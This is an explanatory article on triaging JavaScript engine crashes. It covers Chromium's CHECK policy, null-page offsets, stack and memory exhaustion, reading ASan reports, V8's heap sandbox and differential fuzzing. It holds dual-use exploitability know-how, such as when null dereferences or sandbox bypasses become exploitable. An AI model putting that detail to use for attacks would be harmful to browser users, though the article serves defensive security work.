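Firefox includes some of Chromium's code for sending messages between processes. In 2018, jld reported in *CHECK() in Chromium IPC code should be fatal when not fuzzing* that a failed CHECK in this code no longer stopped the program, because an earlier change had turned it into a warning in all builds. jld had relied on these checks to make problems obvious, but a failure now produced one line in the log and the program went on "to do bad things". No use of CHECK in that code seemed to matter for security at the time.

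The first attempt to restore the aborts failed because they interrupted one of Firefox's own tests. The code was adding a duplicate item to a table, which had previously triggered only a warning that could be overlooked. jld added a workaround, and Firefox 61 included the fix.

CHECK remained a warning in builds for fuzzing, because random data would otherwise keep crashing the browser in unhelpful places. This reverses the usual relation between the builds. A fuzzer could run past a failed CHECK and report memory corruption that a release build would never reach, because it would stop at the CHECK. To know what a check does, a reader has to look up its definition for the build in question.

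### Turning debug-only assertions into CHECKs

A new CHECK can make many bugs useless to attackers before anyone has found or fixed them, but it runs every time the code does, for every user. Chrome's developers argued about this trade-off in 2023, over two lines in casting.h.

The file belongs to Blink, Chrome's page-rendering engine. Blink often needs to convert a reference to a general type of object, such as any item on a page, into a reference to a more specific type, such as an image. The function `To` does this. It had a SECURITY_DCHECK to confirm that the object was of the specific type, but release builds omitted the check and converted the reference anyway, which caused type confusion if the type was wrong. Sprehn had defended the omission in 2016, saying such checks were too slow.

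Vogelheim (2023), in *SECURITY_DCHECK to SECURITY_CHECK in casting.h*, asked whether release builds could include the checks after all. Vogelheim helped run Chrome's reward program, which in 2022 paid $62,500 for 16 memory-corruption bugs that these checks would have caught. Three more such bugs arrived in the first weeks of 2023.

Will Harris later said that about 16 of the bugs in the past year had been in features that Chrome had not yet shipped. Google rewarded the reports because it might otherwise have shipped the bugs. Only about two a year affected the stable version and received CVE numbers. The figure of 16 therefore reflects how often programmers made this mistake more than how often users were exposed to it.

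The main objection was speed. In Vogelheim's measurements, the checks slowed Speedometer, a browser benchmark, by about 0.3% on Apple's M1 processor and 1.5% on Windows. Chrome's limit for a slowdown was 1% overall, and Peter Boström passed on a warning that a loss of that size usually takes many weeks of work to recover. Rick Byers, whom Harris had asked to review the change, found the security argument compelling but did not want to add the checks first and deal with performance later.

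Some developers also doubted how much the checks would add to fuzzing. Dave Tapuska understood that ClusterFuzz had found 84% of the bugs, and ClusterFuzz already ran with the checks on. Hannes Payer suggested better fuzzing to avoid the slowdown. Dana Jansens replied that fuzzing finds individual bugs but cannot rule out a whole class of them. Users put the browser into far more states than any fuzzer does, so a steady supply of known bugs suggested many unknown ones. Alex Gough added that well-resourced attackers can run fuzzers too.

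Jansens's argument seems stronger, because a CHECK stops any faulty conversion that passes through `To`, known or not, while a fuzzer has to find each one separately.

The developers compromised by reducing the time spent on the check. They added a second function, `UnsafeTo`, which checks only in debug builds and is meant for a few places where speed matters most. Michael Lippautz examined a profile of the benchmark and found that three callers accounted for about 73% of the time spent in `To`. One of them tested each object's type twice. After Tapuska changed several of these calls, the time in `To` fell by about two thirds in the next profile.

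On 2 June 2023, Harris announced that `To` now had a CHECK. The same day, Steinar Gunderson reported that Blink's code for page styles had become 2 to 3% slower in one test, and Byers warned that the change might have to be removed if real pages loaded noticeably more slowly. Three days later, Gunderson had found no single place that explained the slowdown, but planned to propose some smaller improvements.

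The change also affects how to classify a crash. Passing a wrong type to `To` was a likely vulnerability in early 2023 versions of Chrome, but in versions with the new CHECK it causes an abort. Passing a wrong type to `UnsafeTo` is still type confusion. A report about such a crash therefore needs the exact version and the function name.

In Vogelheim's thread, several developers wanted to build Chrome without any CHECKs to measure their total overhead. This was difficult because some CHECKs contain a function call that does necessary work, which is safe as long as the CHECK is always compiled in. Matt Denton pointed out that removing the CHECKs would disable Chrome's sandbox on Linux, which limits what a compromised process can do.

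In April 2026, after a rise in bugs found with AI tools, the developers of Dawn, which is Chrome's WebGPU library and not a JavaScript engine, made a similar decision under more pressure. petermcneeley explained why they started with supposedly unreachable code. A switch statement often compiles to a table of addresses. If another bug supplies a value outside the expected range, the program may read an address from beyond the table and jump to it, so a minor bug can give an attacker full control over execution. The new check adds about two instructions per switch.

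The team also planned to turn some ordinary debug-only assertions into release checks, which petermcneeley called more controversial. The first candidates were checks that take only one or two instructions, such as whether an index is in bounds. Bounds checks could be added even to code that runs many times per frame. The plan left out null-pointer checks where the next line would use the pointer, because that line would crash harmlessly.

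petermcneeley expected that the team would probably never be able to remove the new checks, since nobody could be sure that one was unnecessary. But within a year, he or she wrote, it would likely be possible to ask an advanced AI model what would happen if a particular check went away.

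## Null dereferences, stack exhaustion and out-of-memory crashes

The operating system normally stops a program that dereferences a null pointer. It also stops a JavaScript engine if recursion runs past the end of the stack, and an engine usually stops itself when memory runs out. Most of these crashes are harmless, but the harmful ones can look the same in a log.

### Null pointers and the addresses near zero

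A null pointer holds the address zero, but a null dereference often happens at a slightly higher address. The program usually wants one field of an object, so it adds the field's distance from the start of the object, its offset, to the pointer. This invented structure has its offsets in the comments:

```cpp
struct Samples {
  size_t length;         // offset 0x00
  size_t capacity;       // offset 0x08
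  double values[10000];  // starts at offset 0x10
};
```

If `samples` is null, `samples->capacity` reads from address 0x08. The read fails and the process ends, with SIGSEGV on Linux or an access violation on Windows.

ClusterFuzz filed a V8 bug on Chromium's tracker with the crash type "Null-dereference READ" and the address 0x70. The top function in the stack trace is `StackMemory::base`, which V8's profiler had called while sampling the stack. Presumably the pointer to the `StackMemory` object was null and the function tried to read a field 112 bytes into the object. ClusterFuzz later confirmed that the crash no longer occurred.

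Chromium does not count a null dereference as a security bug if the offset is small, fixed and the same every time. It does count one if the offset is larger than 32 KB, or if an attacker might be able to control it. The limit of 32 KB comes from the platforms Chrome supports, all of which keep at least that much memory unmapped, or unavailable to the program, at the bottom of the address space:

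| Platform | Unmapped range, starting at address zero |
|---|---|
| Windows 8 and later | 64 KB |
| macOS and iOS, 64-bit programs | 4 GB by default |
| Linux, supported distributions | At least 64 KB by default |
| Android | 32 KB |
| ChromeOS | At least 32 KB by default |
| Fuchsia | 2 MB |

Suppose `samples` is null and a script can choose the index in `samples->values[index]`. Each element takes 8 bytes, so index 1 gives address 0x10 + 8 = 0x18. Index 4,608 gives 0x9010, about 36 KB above zero. Both accesses crash on Linux, but 0x9010 is outside the range that Android guarantees, and from index 8,190 the address is outside the 64 KB range too.

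A crash at 0x9010 is therefore a security bug under Chrome's rule. This crash at 0x18 is one too, because the script controls the offset and could have chosen a larger one. If 0x18 were the offset of an ordinary field, the crash would be harmless. To distinguish the two cases, a tester has to find the line of source code that produced the address.

A 64-bit program may have nothing mapped in the first 4 GB, even where the system guarantees only that the first 64 KB is unmapped. On Mozilla's tracker, a developer concluded that this was apparently already the case on 64-bit Windows because of a linker setting that prefers higher addresses. A null dereference with a large offset is therefore more likely to crash, but the setting does not guarantee it.

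ASan reports the crash at 0x18 as "SEGV on unknown address 0x000000000018" and adds a hint that the address points to the zero page. A page is the unit in which the system manages memory, usually 4 KB. ASan gives this hint only for addresses in the first page, so it doesn't give it for the crash at 0x9010.

On Linux, a log can also show address zero when the program tried to access a different address. Processors reject non-canonical addresses, which are 64-bit addresses whose top bits do not follow a fixed pattern. According to a comment in test code from V8 (2022), Linux appears to report an access to a non-canonical address as a fault at address zero. V8 produces such addresses on purpose when some of its pointer type checks fail, and an access that always lands on one is not exploitable. But a pointer overwritten with random data will often be non-canonical too, and another script might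 overwrite it with a valid address. If the crash report includes the processor's registers, they usually show which address the program tried to access.

Even a genuine null pointer can be the result of a use-after-free. If the engine frees an object and the memory is later filled with zeros, code that still uses the object will read a null pointer from it, and the log will show a null dereference.

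### When a null pointer does not crash

C++ does not guarantee that dereferencing a null pointer will crash the program. The behaviour is undefined, so the result depends on the machine code the compiler produces. *Deferencing a Pointer Doesn't Guarantee a Crash on a nullptr* (Liao, 2016) describes an example from a code review. A function seemed to dereference its pointer immediately, which would have made a DCHECK redundant, but it didn't crash when the pointer was null.

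Liao wrote three test functions and examined the code Microsoft's compiler generated for them. The first took the address of a field and called a member function that used none of the object's data. The second passed a field to a constructor that ignored it. These two didn't crash because they read no memory through the null pointer. The third crashed because it read a field, at address 4.

Taking the address of a field can also hide the null pointer from later checks:

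```cpp
double* first = &samples->values[0];
if (first) Process(first);
```

If `samples` is null, the first line typically adds 0x10 to zero. The result is not null, so the check on the second line passes and `Process` receives a bad address.

In the discussion of Liao's message, Ilya Sherman argued that a null pointer doesn't matter if the compiled code never uses it to access memory. Antoine Labour replied that a function might store the null pointer in a list without crashing, and the program would crash later when it went through the list. The stack trace would show the later function, not the one that supplied the null pointer. That makes the bug harder to find, although the crash is still an ordinary null dereference.

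An optimising compiler can also delete a null check if the code has already read a field through the pointer, because the compiler may then assume that the pointer is not null. A compiler setting can prevent this. Without that setting, an optimised release build may continue where an unoptimised debug build would have stopped at the check.

### Compressed pointers

The null-page rule applies to ordinary pointers, but V8 stores many references in a shorter form. On 64-bit systems, V8 can keep its JavaScript objects in a 4 GB region called a cage and store each reference as a 32-bit offset from the cage's base address. To follow a reference, it adds the offset to the base address. If the cage starts at 0x2a9d00000000, a field that contains zero leads to that address, not to address zero.

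The base is far from zero. V8's design document for compressed pointers required the heap to stay out of the first 4 GB of the address space.

V8 puts its read-only heap, which holds basic values such as `undefined` and `true`, at the start of the cage. A read through a zeroed reference may therefore return part of that heap instead of crashing, and the engine would continue with the wrong data. A write would probably crash, assuming V8 protects the read-only heap from writes.

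When such an access does crash, the address in the log is large and can look like a wild pointer, but it may come from a zeroed reference if it ends in digits like 00000007 or ffffffff. The cage is aligned to 4 GB, so its base always ends in eight hexadecimal zeros. A reference to an object on the heap has 1 as its last bit, which V8 subtracts when it calculates a field's address. With a zeroed reference, the field at offset 8 would be at 0x2a9d00000007 in the example, and the first field would be at 0x2a9cffffffff, one byte before the cage.

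V8 still uses ordinary C++ pointers for much of its internal data. The pointer in ClusterFuzz's report was probably one of them, since the crash occurred at address 0x70.

In *V8 Sandbox*, saelo (2022) explained that an empty ArrayBuffer, a JavaScript object that holds raw bytes, could reasonably have a null pointer to its data. V8 now stores this pointer as an offset into the sandbox, a large region of memory meant to contain the damage from corrupted objects, so a null value would refer to the start of the sandbox. Converting it back to a real null pointer would take extra time and could be unsafe, since a large index might reach memory in the first few gigabytes of the address space. V8 therefore forbids null here and points empty buffers to a special empty object.

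Another solution is to leave the first page of a compressed region unmapped, which recreates the protection at address zero. A comment in the copy of V8 included in Cobalt, Google's software for running web applications on televisions, recommends this for memory that V8 uses internally.

WebKit added similar protection to its memory allocator in May 2026. Plutowski (2026), in *[libpas] Start of compact reservation should be preceded by a guard page*, noted that a zeroed compact pointer led to the memory just before the allocator's region. An unchecked access could corrupt anything the program had mapped there, even if it belonged to another part of the program. WebKit put a guard page, which the program may not access, in front of the region so that these accesses would crash. Plutowski called the change a hardening measure and didn't cite any bug that had done such damage.

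### Stack exhaustion

Each function call uses some memory on the stack, which usually grows from higher addresses to lower ones. A function that calls itself without end will use it all up:

```js
function f() { f(); }
f();
```

A script that recurses too deeply does not normally crash the engine. Each engine sets its own stack limit and checks it as functions start. If the limit is reached, V8 and JavaScriptCore throw a RangeError, while SpiderMonkey throws an InternalError with the message "too much recursion". The limit has to leave some of the real stack unused. V8 is written on the assumption that the operating system provides at least 1 MB of stack, and it won't compile if its default limit plus a small allowance exceeds 1 MB.

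The engine can crash when its C++ code recurses without checking the stack limit, for example while processing deeply nested source code. Testers can also cause a crash by using the `--stack-size` flag to raise V8's limit above the real stack size. Unoptimised and ASan builds usually need more stack for each call, so they may run out where a release build would not.

A program that exhausts its stack runs into guard pages below the stack, or into a gap that serves the same purpose. On Linux, according to V8's test code, the kernel leaves a 1 MB gap by default below the main thread's stack. The program has to create the guard regions for its other threads, and these are usually smaller. Accessing the kernel's gap produces the fault code SEGV_MAPERR, which means nothing is mapped at the address, while accessing a guard region produces SEGV_ACCERR, which means the program lacks permission.

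When stack exhaustion causes a crash, the faulting address is usually just below the stack. ASan reports this as "stack-overflow". It uses "stack-buffer-overflow" for an access outside a local variable, which counts as memory corruption.

Stack exhaustion sometimes produces no useful crash message, because the code that reports the crash also needs stack space. Programs can give that code a separate stack. V8's test code does this only for the main thread, so the crash handler may also crash if a background thread has used up its stack.

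Chromium treats stack exhaustion as denial of service, which it does not count as a security bug. It makes an exception if an attacker can get past the guard pages without touching them. This could happen in a function with very large local variables, or in one that uses a variable-length array or `alloca()` to reserve an amount of stack memory that the attacker controls.

Suppose a background thread has 1 KB of stack left and a 4 KB guard page below it. It calls a function that reserves 64 KB for a local array and first writes to the array's lowest address. The write lands 63 KB below the end of the stack, far beyond the guard page. If the program has other data there, the write corrupts it without a crash. Compilers can prevent this by adding code that touches each page in turn, so that the program hits the guard page first.

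Deep recursion can also expose bugs in exception handling. The engine's stack check may throw an exception in the middle of an operation, and C++ code that does not handle it properly may leave an object half-finished. If the engine later crashes while using that object, the cause is the mishandled exception rather than stack exhaustion, even though the script contains runaway recursion.

### Running out of memory

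A script can fill an array until no memory is left. V8 limits the size of its JavaScript heap and tries to free space by collecting garbage as the heap nears that limit. If this doesn't free enough space, V8 calls a fatal-error handler and ends the process. In the `d8` shell, the message starts with "Fatal JavaScript out of memory". Programs that embed V8 can supply their own handler, so the wording may differ elsewhere.

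SpiderMonkey more often turns a failed allocation into an "out of memory" exception that the script can catch. Where it cannot recover, it deliberately aborts with a message containing "[unhandlable oom]". In JavaScriptCore, some allocation functions let the caller handle the failure, often with an out-of-memory exception, while others end the process immediately. In a release build, an immediate exit may leave only a trap signal, and in that case the stack trace is the best evidence of the cause.

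A request can also be too large regardless of how much memory is free. The engine often throws an ordinary exception, such as the RangeError in ahaji…'s case or SpiderMonkey's "allocation size overflow". But V8 aborts with "Fatal JavaScript invalid size error" if an internal array would exceed the maximum length. Calling `push` often enough can cause this, because V8 allocates extra room when it enlarges an array. JavaScriptCore's C++ containers also end the process if a requested capacity is too large.

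None of these aborts involves a wild memory access, because the engine stops before using the memory it failed to allocate. Still, a negative or implausibly large size in the message may mean that the engine calculated the size wrongly. Someone then has to find out whether other code uses the same size without checking it.

Chromium does not consider running out of memory a failed invariant, since the browser cannot fully control how much memory is available. If the process can't recover, developers should end it with `base::ImmediateCrash()` instead of a CHECK, so that nobody treats the crash as a bug in Chromium.

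The operating system may also kill the process before the engine reaches its own limit. On Linux it usually does this with signal 9, which a command shell shows as exit code 137, and the engine cannot print a message first. Fuzzers also set memory limits. One command in Chromium's *Reproducing Crashes from ClusterFuzz* limits the program to 2,048 MB, so a script could exceed the limit in a test and still run normally in a browser.

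### When the program continues after a failed allocation

The standard C function `malloc` returns a null pointer if it cannot provide the requested memory. This invented code doesn't check for that:

```cpp
double* data =
    static_cast<double*>(malloc(count * sizeof(double)));
if (index < count) data[index] = value;
```

If a script can set `count` to a trillion, the program requests 8 TB and `malloc` will probably fail, leaving `data` null. The bounds check still accepts any index below a trillion, so the program writes to address `index * 8`. With index 3, it crashes at 0x18, which looks like a harmless null dereference. A larger index could reach memory that the program uses. Under Chrome's rule, this is a security bug because the attacker may control the offset.

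A null check after `malloc` would fix the bug. An allocator that ends the process when allocation fails would also prevent it, and Chrome's ordinary allocation functions generally work that way.

ASan replaces the program's allocator with its own, and the setting `allocator_may_return_null` controls what happens when an allocation fails. The setting is off by default in the sanitizer code that FreeBSD includes, so ASan ends the program when memory runs out or when a single request exceeds ASan's maximum size. In the example, ASan would stop the program at `malloc` and report an allocation failure, so the faulty write on the last line would never happen. With the setting off, ASan also ends correct programs that would have checked for null and recovered.

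Chromium's sample settings for reproducing ClusterFuzz crashes make ASan return a null pointer when an allocation fails. If the program doesn't check for the null pointer, it can crash near address zero. Users can't encounter that crash if the shipped program's allocator ends the process when an allocation fails. The settings also make ASan hold back up to 256 MB of freed memory to help detect use-after-free errors, so a script may run out of memory sooner than it would in a release build.

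## Memory corruption and how it shows in a crash

The same programming mistake can cause an out-of-bounds access, a use-after-free or a type confusion. This invented function rounds every number in an array:

```cpp
void Array::RoundAll() {
  for (size_t i = 0; i < length_; i++) {
    double number = ToNumber(data_[i]);
    data_[i] = Round(number);
  }
}
```

The loop compares `i` with the array's length before it reads an element. But JavaScript lets an object define its own conversion to a number, so `ToNumber` may run a function from the script. If that function shortens the array, the engine may move the elements to a smaller block of memory, and the last line then writes past the end of the block. In a blog post, V8's developers use a similar function to explain engine vulnerabilities. They add that such simple cases have become rare, partly because fuzzers have improved.

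If the programmer had saved the old block's address in a local variable before the loop, the write would go to memory that the engine had already released, which is a use-after-free. Type confusion could occur if the script's function stored an object in an array that had held only plain numbers. The engine might switch the array to a format that holds references while `RoundAll` kept writing plain numbers into it. The engine would later treat one of those numbers as a reference.

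A JIT compiler can make the same mistake by removing a bounds check that seems redundant, as in the SpiderMonkey bug that Iain Ireland judged probably exploitable. The memory error is then in the machine code the compiler generates, not in its own C++ code. V8's developers therefore describe most V8 vulnerabilities as logic errors that lead to memory corruption. They argue that rewriting V8 in a memory-safe language such as Rust would not prevent its compiler errors, which account for about half of the V8 bugs that people have exploited.

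A bad memory access is often far from its cause in the code. *State-Aware Fuzzing of JavaScript Engines with LLM-Guided Instrumentation* (Wong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examines 35 fixed vulnerabilities from Google's v8CTF programme, which collects working exploits for V8. In 31 of them, one function or phase of the engine established a condition that another then broke or relied on.

CVE-2022-1134 is a type confusion in V8. V8 speeds up repeated property reads by saving a small routine, called a handler, for the kind of object it has seen. The handler here was for DOMRect, a browser object that represents a rectangle. V8 checked the object where the property lookup started, which was a DOMRect, but ran the handler on a different object that was not a DOMRect.

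In V8 issue 391907159, the garbage collector marked a piece of WebAssembly support code for removal, but a cache reused it before the collector finished. V8 then freed the code while something still referred to it.

### Why the crash comes later

An array of three 8-byte numbers might occupy addresses 0x1000 to 0x1017, with another object starting at 0x1018. The second object begins with a header that records its type. If the engine writes a number to index 3 of the array, it overwrites that header. Both objects belong to the same process, so the operating system doesn't stop the write and the script keeps running.

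The damage may show only when the garbage collector reaches the second object. The collector reads the header to find the object's size and which of its fields are references. If the header now contains an arbitrary number, the collector may follow it to an invalid address and crash. The stack trace will list garbage-collection functions because the function that made the bad write has already returned.

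The garbage collector's timing depends on how much memory the script has used, so an unrelated change to the script can move the crash or make it disappear. If the process exits before anything uses the damaged object, there is no crash. Options that make the collector run more often, such as SpiderMonkey's `gczeal`, can shorten the delay between the corrupting write and the crash.

Code that moves data can also leave outdated pointers behind. The fuzzer built by Wachter and colleagues found a bug in V8's `array.shift`, which removes an array's first element. V8 did not update copies of a pointer that compiled code had temporarily saved on the stack. A debug assertion caught the error, and Google already knew about the bug.

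### Reading a sanitizer report

ASan can often detect the bad access itself, before the damage spreads. It surrounds each memory allocation with red zones, which the program should never touch, and adds a test before reads and writes in the C++ code. This shortened, invented report comes from an array with room for three numbers:

```text
ERROR: AddressSanitizer: heap-buffer-overflow on address 0x603000000058
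WRITE of size 8 at 0x603000000058 thread T0
    #0 Values::Set(unsigned long, double) values.cc:41
    #1 Values::Smooth() values.cc:77
0x603000000058 is located 0 bytes after 24-byte region
    [0x603000000040,0x603000000058)
allocated by thread T0 here:
    #0 operator new[](unsigned long)
    #1 Values::Values(unsigned long) values.cc:12
```

The write started at the first byte after the array, where index 3 would be. In a build without ASan, it would have overwritten whatever was stored there.

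A bad read is usually less serious than a bad write. Chromium's *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues* rate memory corruption in V8 as high severity and an out-of-bounds read in a renderer, the process that displays web pages, as low. However, Chromium treats a read in an ASan report as a write unless the read is small. The guidelines do not explain why, but a likely reason is that ASan normally stops the program at the first error. If the code reads a pointer from a freed object and writes through it on the next line, the report shows only the read.

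The access size, 8 bytes here, fits a floating-point number or a 64-bit pointer. It applies to a single access, and a loop could repeat the write many times. A large size in a function that copies memory may mean that the engine miscalculated a length. An analyst then has to check whether the script can influence that length.

A tester can also check whether the address depends on values in the script. If the script sets the index, changing it from 3 to 4 should move the write 8 bytes further from the array. The distance matters more than the address because the array may be somewhere else in each run. A matching change is good evidence that the script influences where the write lands, but it does not show that the script can reach any distance or control the value written. If the distance stays the same, it may still depend on something the tester did not change.

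The stack trace identifies the code that made the access. In the example, `Set` may have done what its caller requested, so the mistake could be in `Smooth` or in earlier code that is no longer on the stack. Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ* requests complete traces with function names, from an ASan build that uses Chrome's normal hardening settings. Without those settings, ASan might report an out-of-bounds access where the shipped browser would deliberately abort.

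The ASan report ends with the allocation history of the object that was probably involved. ASan picks the allocation nearest to the bad address, so that allocation may be unrelated to the bug if the access landed far from the intended object.

The message at the top also determines how much history there is:

| ASan message | What happened | History in the report |
|---|---|---|
| heap-buffer-overflow | The program touched a red zone beside an allocation | Where the program allocated the memory |
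| heap-use-after-free | The program touched memory it had released | Where it allocated and released the memory |
| use-after-poison | The program touched memory that its own code had marked as off limits | Often none |
| SEGV on unknown address | The operating system stopped an access that ASan's tests had not caught | None |

In an ASan report of a use-after-free, the stack trace for the free is often the most useful part, because it shows which operation freed the object while other code still had a pointer to it. ASan delays the reuse of freed memory, so the memory is usually still unused when the bad access happens. In a release build, other data may already occupy it. The report can't show what that data would be, or whether a script could choose it.

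MiraclePtr, a Chrome protection against use-after-free bugs, covers pointers of a special C++ type, `raw_ptr`. ASan reports for Chrome show whether MiraclePtr covers the reported memory access. Chromium treats a bug marked "PROTECTED" as an ordinary functional bug, because MiraclePtr should make the crash non-exploitable in regular builds. A bug marked "NOT PROTECTED" counts as a security bug.

Chrome's developers also have a detector for dangling pointers, which point to objects that no longer exist. A dangling pointer alone does not count as a vulnerability in Chrome, because it does no harm until the program uses it. The reporter has to show memory corruption, for example with an ASan crash that occurs when the detector is off.

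### Addresses that mislead

A crash at address zero can come from type confusion. If C++ code in the engine treats the number 1.1 as a pointer, the eight bytes that store 1.1 become the address 0x3ff199999999999a. This address is non-canonical, so Linux may report the crash at address zero, and the log will look like a null dereference.

A real null pointer can come from an out-of-bounds read as well as from a use-after-free. If the engine reads past the end of a list of pointers and finds a zero there, it will crash near address zero when it uses that zero as a pointer. If other data had followed the list, the engine might have used a valid address instead.

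Conversely, an alarming address may have little value to an attacker. This invented code forgets to set `kind`:

```cpp
int kind;
int weight = kWeights[kind];
statistics_.Add(weight);
```

The variable contains whatever was left in that memory, so the second line may read from a distant address and crash. If a script cannot influence `kind` or see the statistics, all it can do is crash the page. Chromium's guidelines rate uncontrolled single-byte reads as low severity in any process. But the address alone is not enough to tell whether the read is uncontrolled, because the leftover value could be a number from the script. Someone has to find out what was in that memory before.

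### What AddressSanitizer misses

ASan does not instrument the machine code that the JIT compiler generates, so it does not detect out-of-bounds writes by that code. C++ code may later crash on the damaged data, and ASan may then report "SEGV on unknown address" with no allocation history. An ordinary null dereference can produce the same message, so the message alone is not enough to identify the cause.

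ASan can also miss errors inside the engine's own heap. V8 obtains large blocks of memory from the operating system and divides them into JavaScript objects itself. ASan generally treats each block as one valid region, with no red zones between the objects. In the example with the overwritten header, ASan would probably miss the write even if C++ code made it. Developers can mark unused parts of the heap as off limits, but this doesn't catch a write from one object into its neighbour, because both are in use.

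Memory tagging, a hardware feature that gives a pointer and its memory matching labels, has a similar problem in V8. According to V8's developers, the engine's compressed pointers have no room for labels, so the whole heap would have to share one label and the hardware could not distinguish between objects in it.

ASan misses some errors even in ordinary C++ memory. A write can skip over a red zone and land in another valid object. A type confusion may read the wrong field of an object without leaving its bounds. And if a program uses a freed object after ASan has allowed its memory to be reused, the access looks valid.

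A clean ASan run is weak evidence that a JIT bug is harmless. In March 2026, Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* made Firefox rewards conditional on a simple, reproducible test case, such as a demonstration with an ASan build. Chromium's *Security for Agents*, which advises AI agents that look for bugs in Chrome, accepts either an ASan failure or a failed DCHECK as evidence of a V8 code-execution bug.

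In builds that include it, V8's `--verify-heap` option makes the engine check the objects in its heap around garbage collections. The check can detect, for example, a header that no longer points to a valid type description. The engine then fails closer to the bad write, but the failure does not identify the code responsible. If the write replaced one ordinary number with another, the object is still well formed and passes the check.

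### Comparing results between execution modes

Some serious compiler bugs, such as the V8 bug that confused 0.0 with −0.0, can produce a wrong value without a crash. Differential testing looks for such values by running the same script in two ways that should give the same result, for example with and without the optimising compilers, and comparing the two runs. Older tools added JavaScript code to record selected variables, but that code can change how the compiler optimises the script and so hide the bug.

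DUMPLING, the fuzzer by Wachter and colleagues, records the values inside V8. V8 already has a method for reconstructing all the variables when a guard in optimised code returns execution to the slower code. DUMPLING uses this method to save the variables at each guard, then lets the optimised code continue. It runs the script again without the optimising compilers and saves the variables at the corresponding places. DUMPLING reports a bug if any state from the optimised run does not also appear in the same call of the same function in the other run.

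Many differences have innocent causes. A script that reads the time or generates a random number will produce different values in two correct runs. Wachter and colleagues changed V8 to give fixed answers in such cases and repeated each suspicious test. They then compared their fuzzer with two older differential fuzzers, giving each ten runs of three days:

| Fuzzer | Differences reported | Genuine differences |
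|---|---|---|
| FuzzJIT | 54 | 0 |
| JIT-Picker | 6,823 | 10, all from one bug |
| DUMPLING | 16 | 16, from at least three bugs |

The researchers sorted the reports by hand, including those from their own tool. DUMPLING's extra work also slows it down. It completed 52 million executions in 72 hours, compared with 64 million for Fuzzilli, the ordinary fuzzer it is based on.

DUMPLING found ten V8 bugs, including those found during its development. Eight showed up as differences between the runs, and two as failed assertions that others had already reported. Google paid $11,000 in rewards for the findings.

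In one of these bugs, optimised code created an object with a non-enumerable property, which a loop over the object's properties would skip. The interpreter created the same object correctly. Neither run crashed, and the script did not store the object in a variable. Yet the researchers wrote that the bug would have been exploitable with known techniques if the compiler had instead lost the attribute that lets a script delete or redefine the property.

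Another bug made the compiler shift very large integers incorrectly. Wachter and colleagues pointed out that this could affect cryptographic code, which often relies on exact integer arithmetic. A wrong value can therefore be a security problem even without corrupting memory.

Chromium rates a V8 bug as medium severity if different compilers return different results, and rates memory corruption in V8 one level higher. A bug of the first kind could move up to the higher rating if someone found a script in which the wrong result led to a bad write.

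Differential testing cannot find a mistake that affects both runs equally. If `RoundAll` were a built-in C++ function, the optimised and unoptimised scripts would call the same faulty code and might well produce the same wrong state.

### V8's heap sandbox

V8's developers expect more memory corruption in the engine's heap, so they try to confine the damage with the heap sandbox, a region of addresses, normally one terabyte, that contains the JavaScript objects. It is separate from the operating system's sandbox, which limits what the whole renderer process can do.

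When an object in V8's heap sandbox refers to something else in the sandbox, it stores the distance from the sandbox's start as a 40-bit number instead of an ordinary pointer. An attacker who overwrites this number can choose another place in the sandbox, but 40 bits cannot express a distance of more than a terabyte. If the object refers to something outside, it stores an index into a table of pointers. This table, the stack, V8's bytecode and its records about compiled code are all outside the sandbox. According to V8's developers, the sandbox slows typical workloads by about 1% or less.

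An attacker needs a second bug, called a sandbox bypass, to change memory elsewhere in the process. In an invented example from V8's blog post, code outside the sandbox creates a list sized by an object's total property count, then fills part of it using the count of properties stored directly in the object. The second count should never be larger than the first, but both come from inside the sandbox, so an attacker who has already corrupted the object can change one of them and cause a write past the end of the list. Most bypasses known at the time were simple errors of this kind, which bounds checks can stop. Chrome's hardened C++ library would now catch this one.

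saelo's description of the sandbox assumes that an attacker can change anything inside it at any moment. The sandbox has failed if the attacker can corrupt memory outside. The design does not promise to prevent reads outside, since hardware side channels may allow them anyway. Chromium's advice to AI agents describes the sandbox as confining both reads and writes, which is a stronger claim than V8's own definition supports.

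V8 has a test mode that simulates an attacker who can corrupt memory inside its sandbox. A special build gives scripts a `Sandbox` object that lets them overwrite this memory directly. If the engine then crashes on an access inside the sandbox, V8 prints a message that it caught a "harmless memory access violation". In this mode, "harmless" means only that the sandbox contained the corruption. The same crash in an ordinary build, without the `Sandbox` object, could be evidence of a V8 vulnerability.

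The test mode also reports reads outside the sandbox as violations, although they do not break the sandbox's guarantee. saelo explains that filtering them out would be difficult, and that the bug behind such a read may also allow a write. A test case that uses the `Sandbox` object shows what could happen after another bug had corrupted the heap, but not that a normal web page can reach that state.

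Chrome began paying rewards for bypasses of V8's heap sandbox in April 2024 and revised the rules that November. Its current severity guidelines rate memory corruption in V8 as high severity even if it stays inside the sandbox. The advice for AI agents, which is separate from the reward rules, calls escapes from the heap sandbox "very valuable" and corruption inside it "less valuable but still valuable".

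The rewards announced in October 2026 do not follow that order exactly. According to Help Net Security's *Google quadruples Chrome bug bounty base pay* (2026), V8 sandbox issues earn a flat $5,000 and V8 logic bugs $4,000, while writes and use-after-free bugs in the renderer can earn up to $8,000. Readers therefore cannot reliably tell from the size of a reward whether a bug crosses the sandbox boundary.

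The V8 sandbox has to be included at compile time. It is on by default in supported 64-bit versions of Chrome, but 32-bit builds cannot have it because it needs too much address space, and other products that use V8 may leave it out. In programs without the sandbox, a corrupted object can still contain an ordinary pointer to any part of the process's memory.

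## Reproducing a crash on a release build

Fuzzers run JavaScript engines under unusual conditions, with extra checks, special flags and instrumented code. To find out whether a crash can also happen to users, a tester removes these conditions one at a time:

1. Record the source revision, build settings and command line from the report.
2. Repeat the crash on the original build or an exact copy of it.
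3. Confirm that debug-only assertions are on in that build.
4. Build the same revision without assertions, once plain and once with ASan.
5. Remove the test-only flags one by one.
6. Run the script in an engine shell with the shipped settings, then in the browser.
7. If the crash is unstable, repeat each test often enough to trust a clean result.

A tester who changes everything at once and sees no crash can't tell which change made the difference.

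### Repeating the original crash

Engines change many times a day, and a later change may fix a bug, hide it or move the crash elsewhere. The V8 fuzzing report on Chromium's tracker came from a build with `dcheck_always_on = true`. The person who filed it later wrote that neither they nor the fuzzer had been able to reproduce the crash on the newest revision since about 8 November. Someone may have fixed the bug, or an unrelated change may have stopped the script from reaching it.

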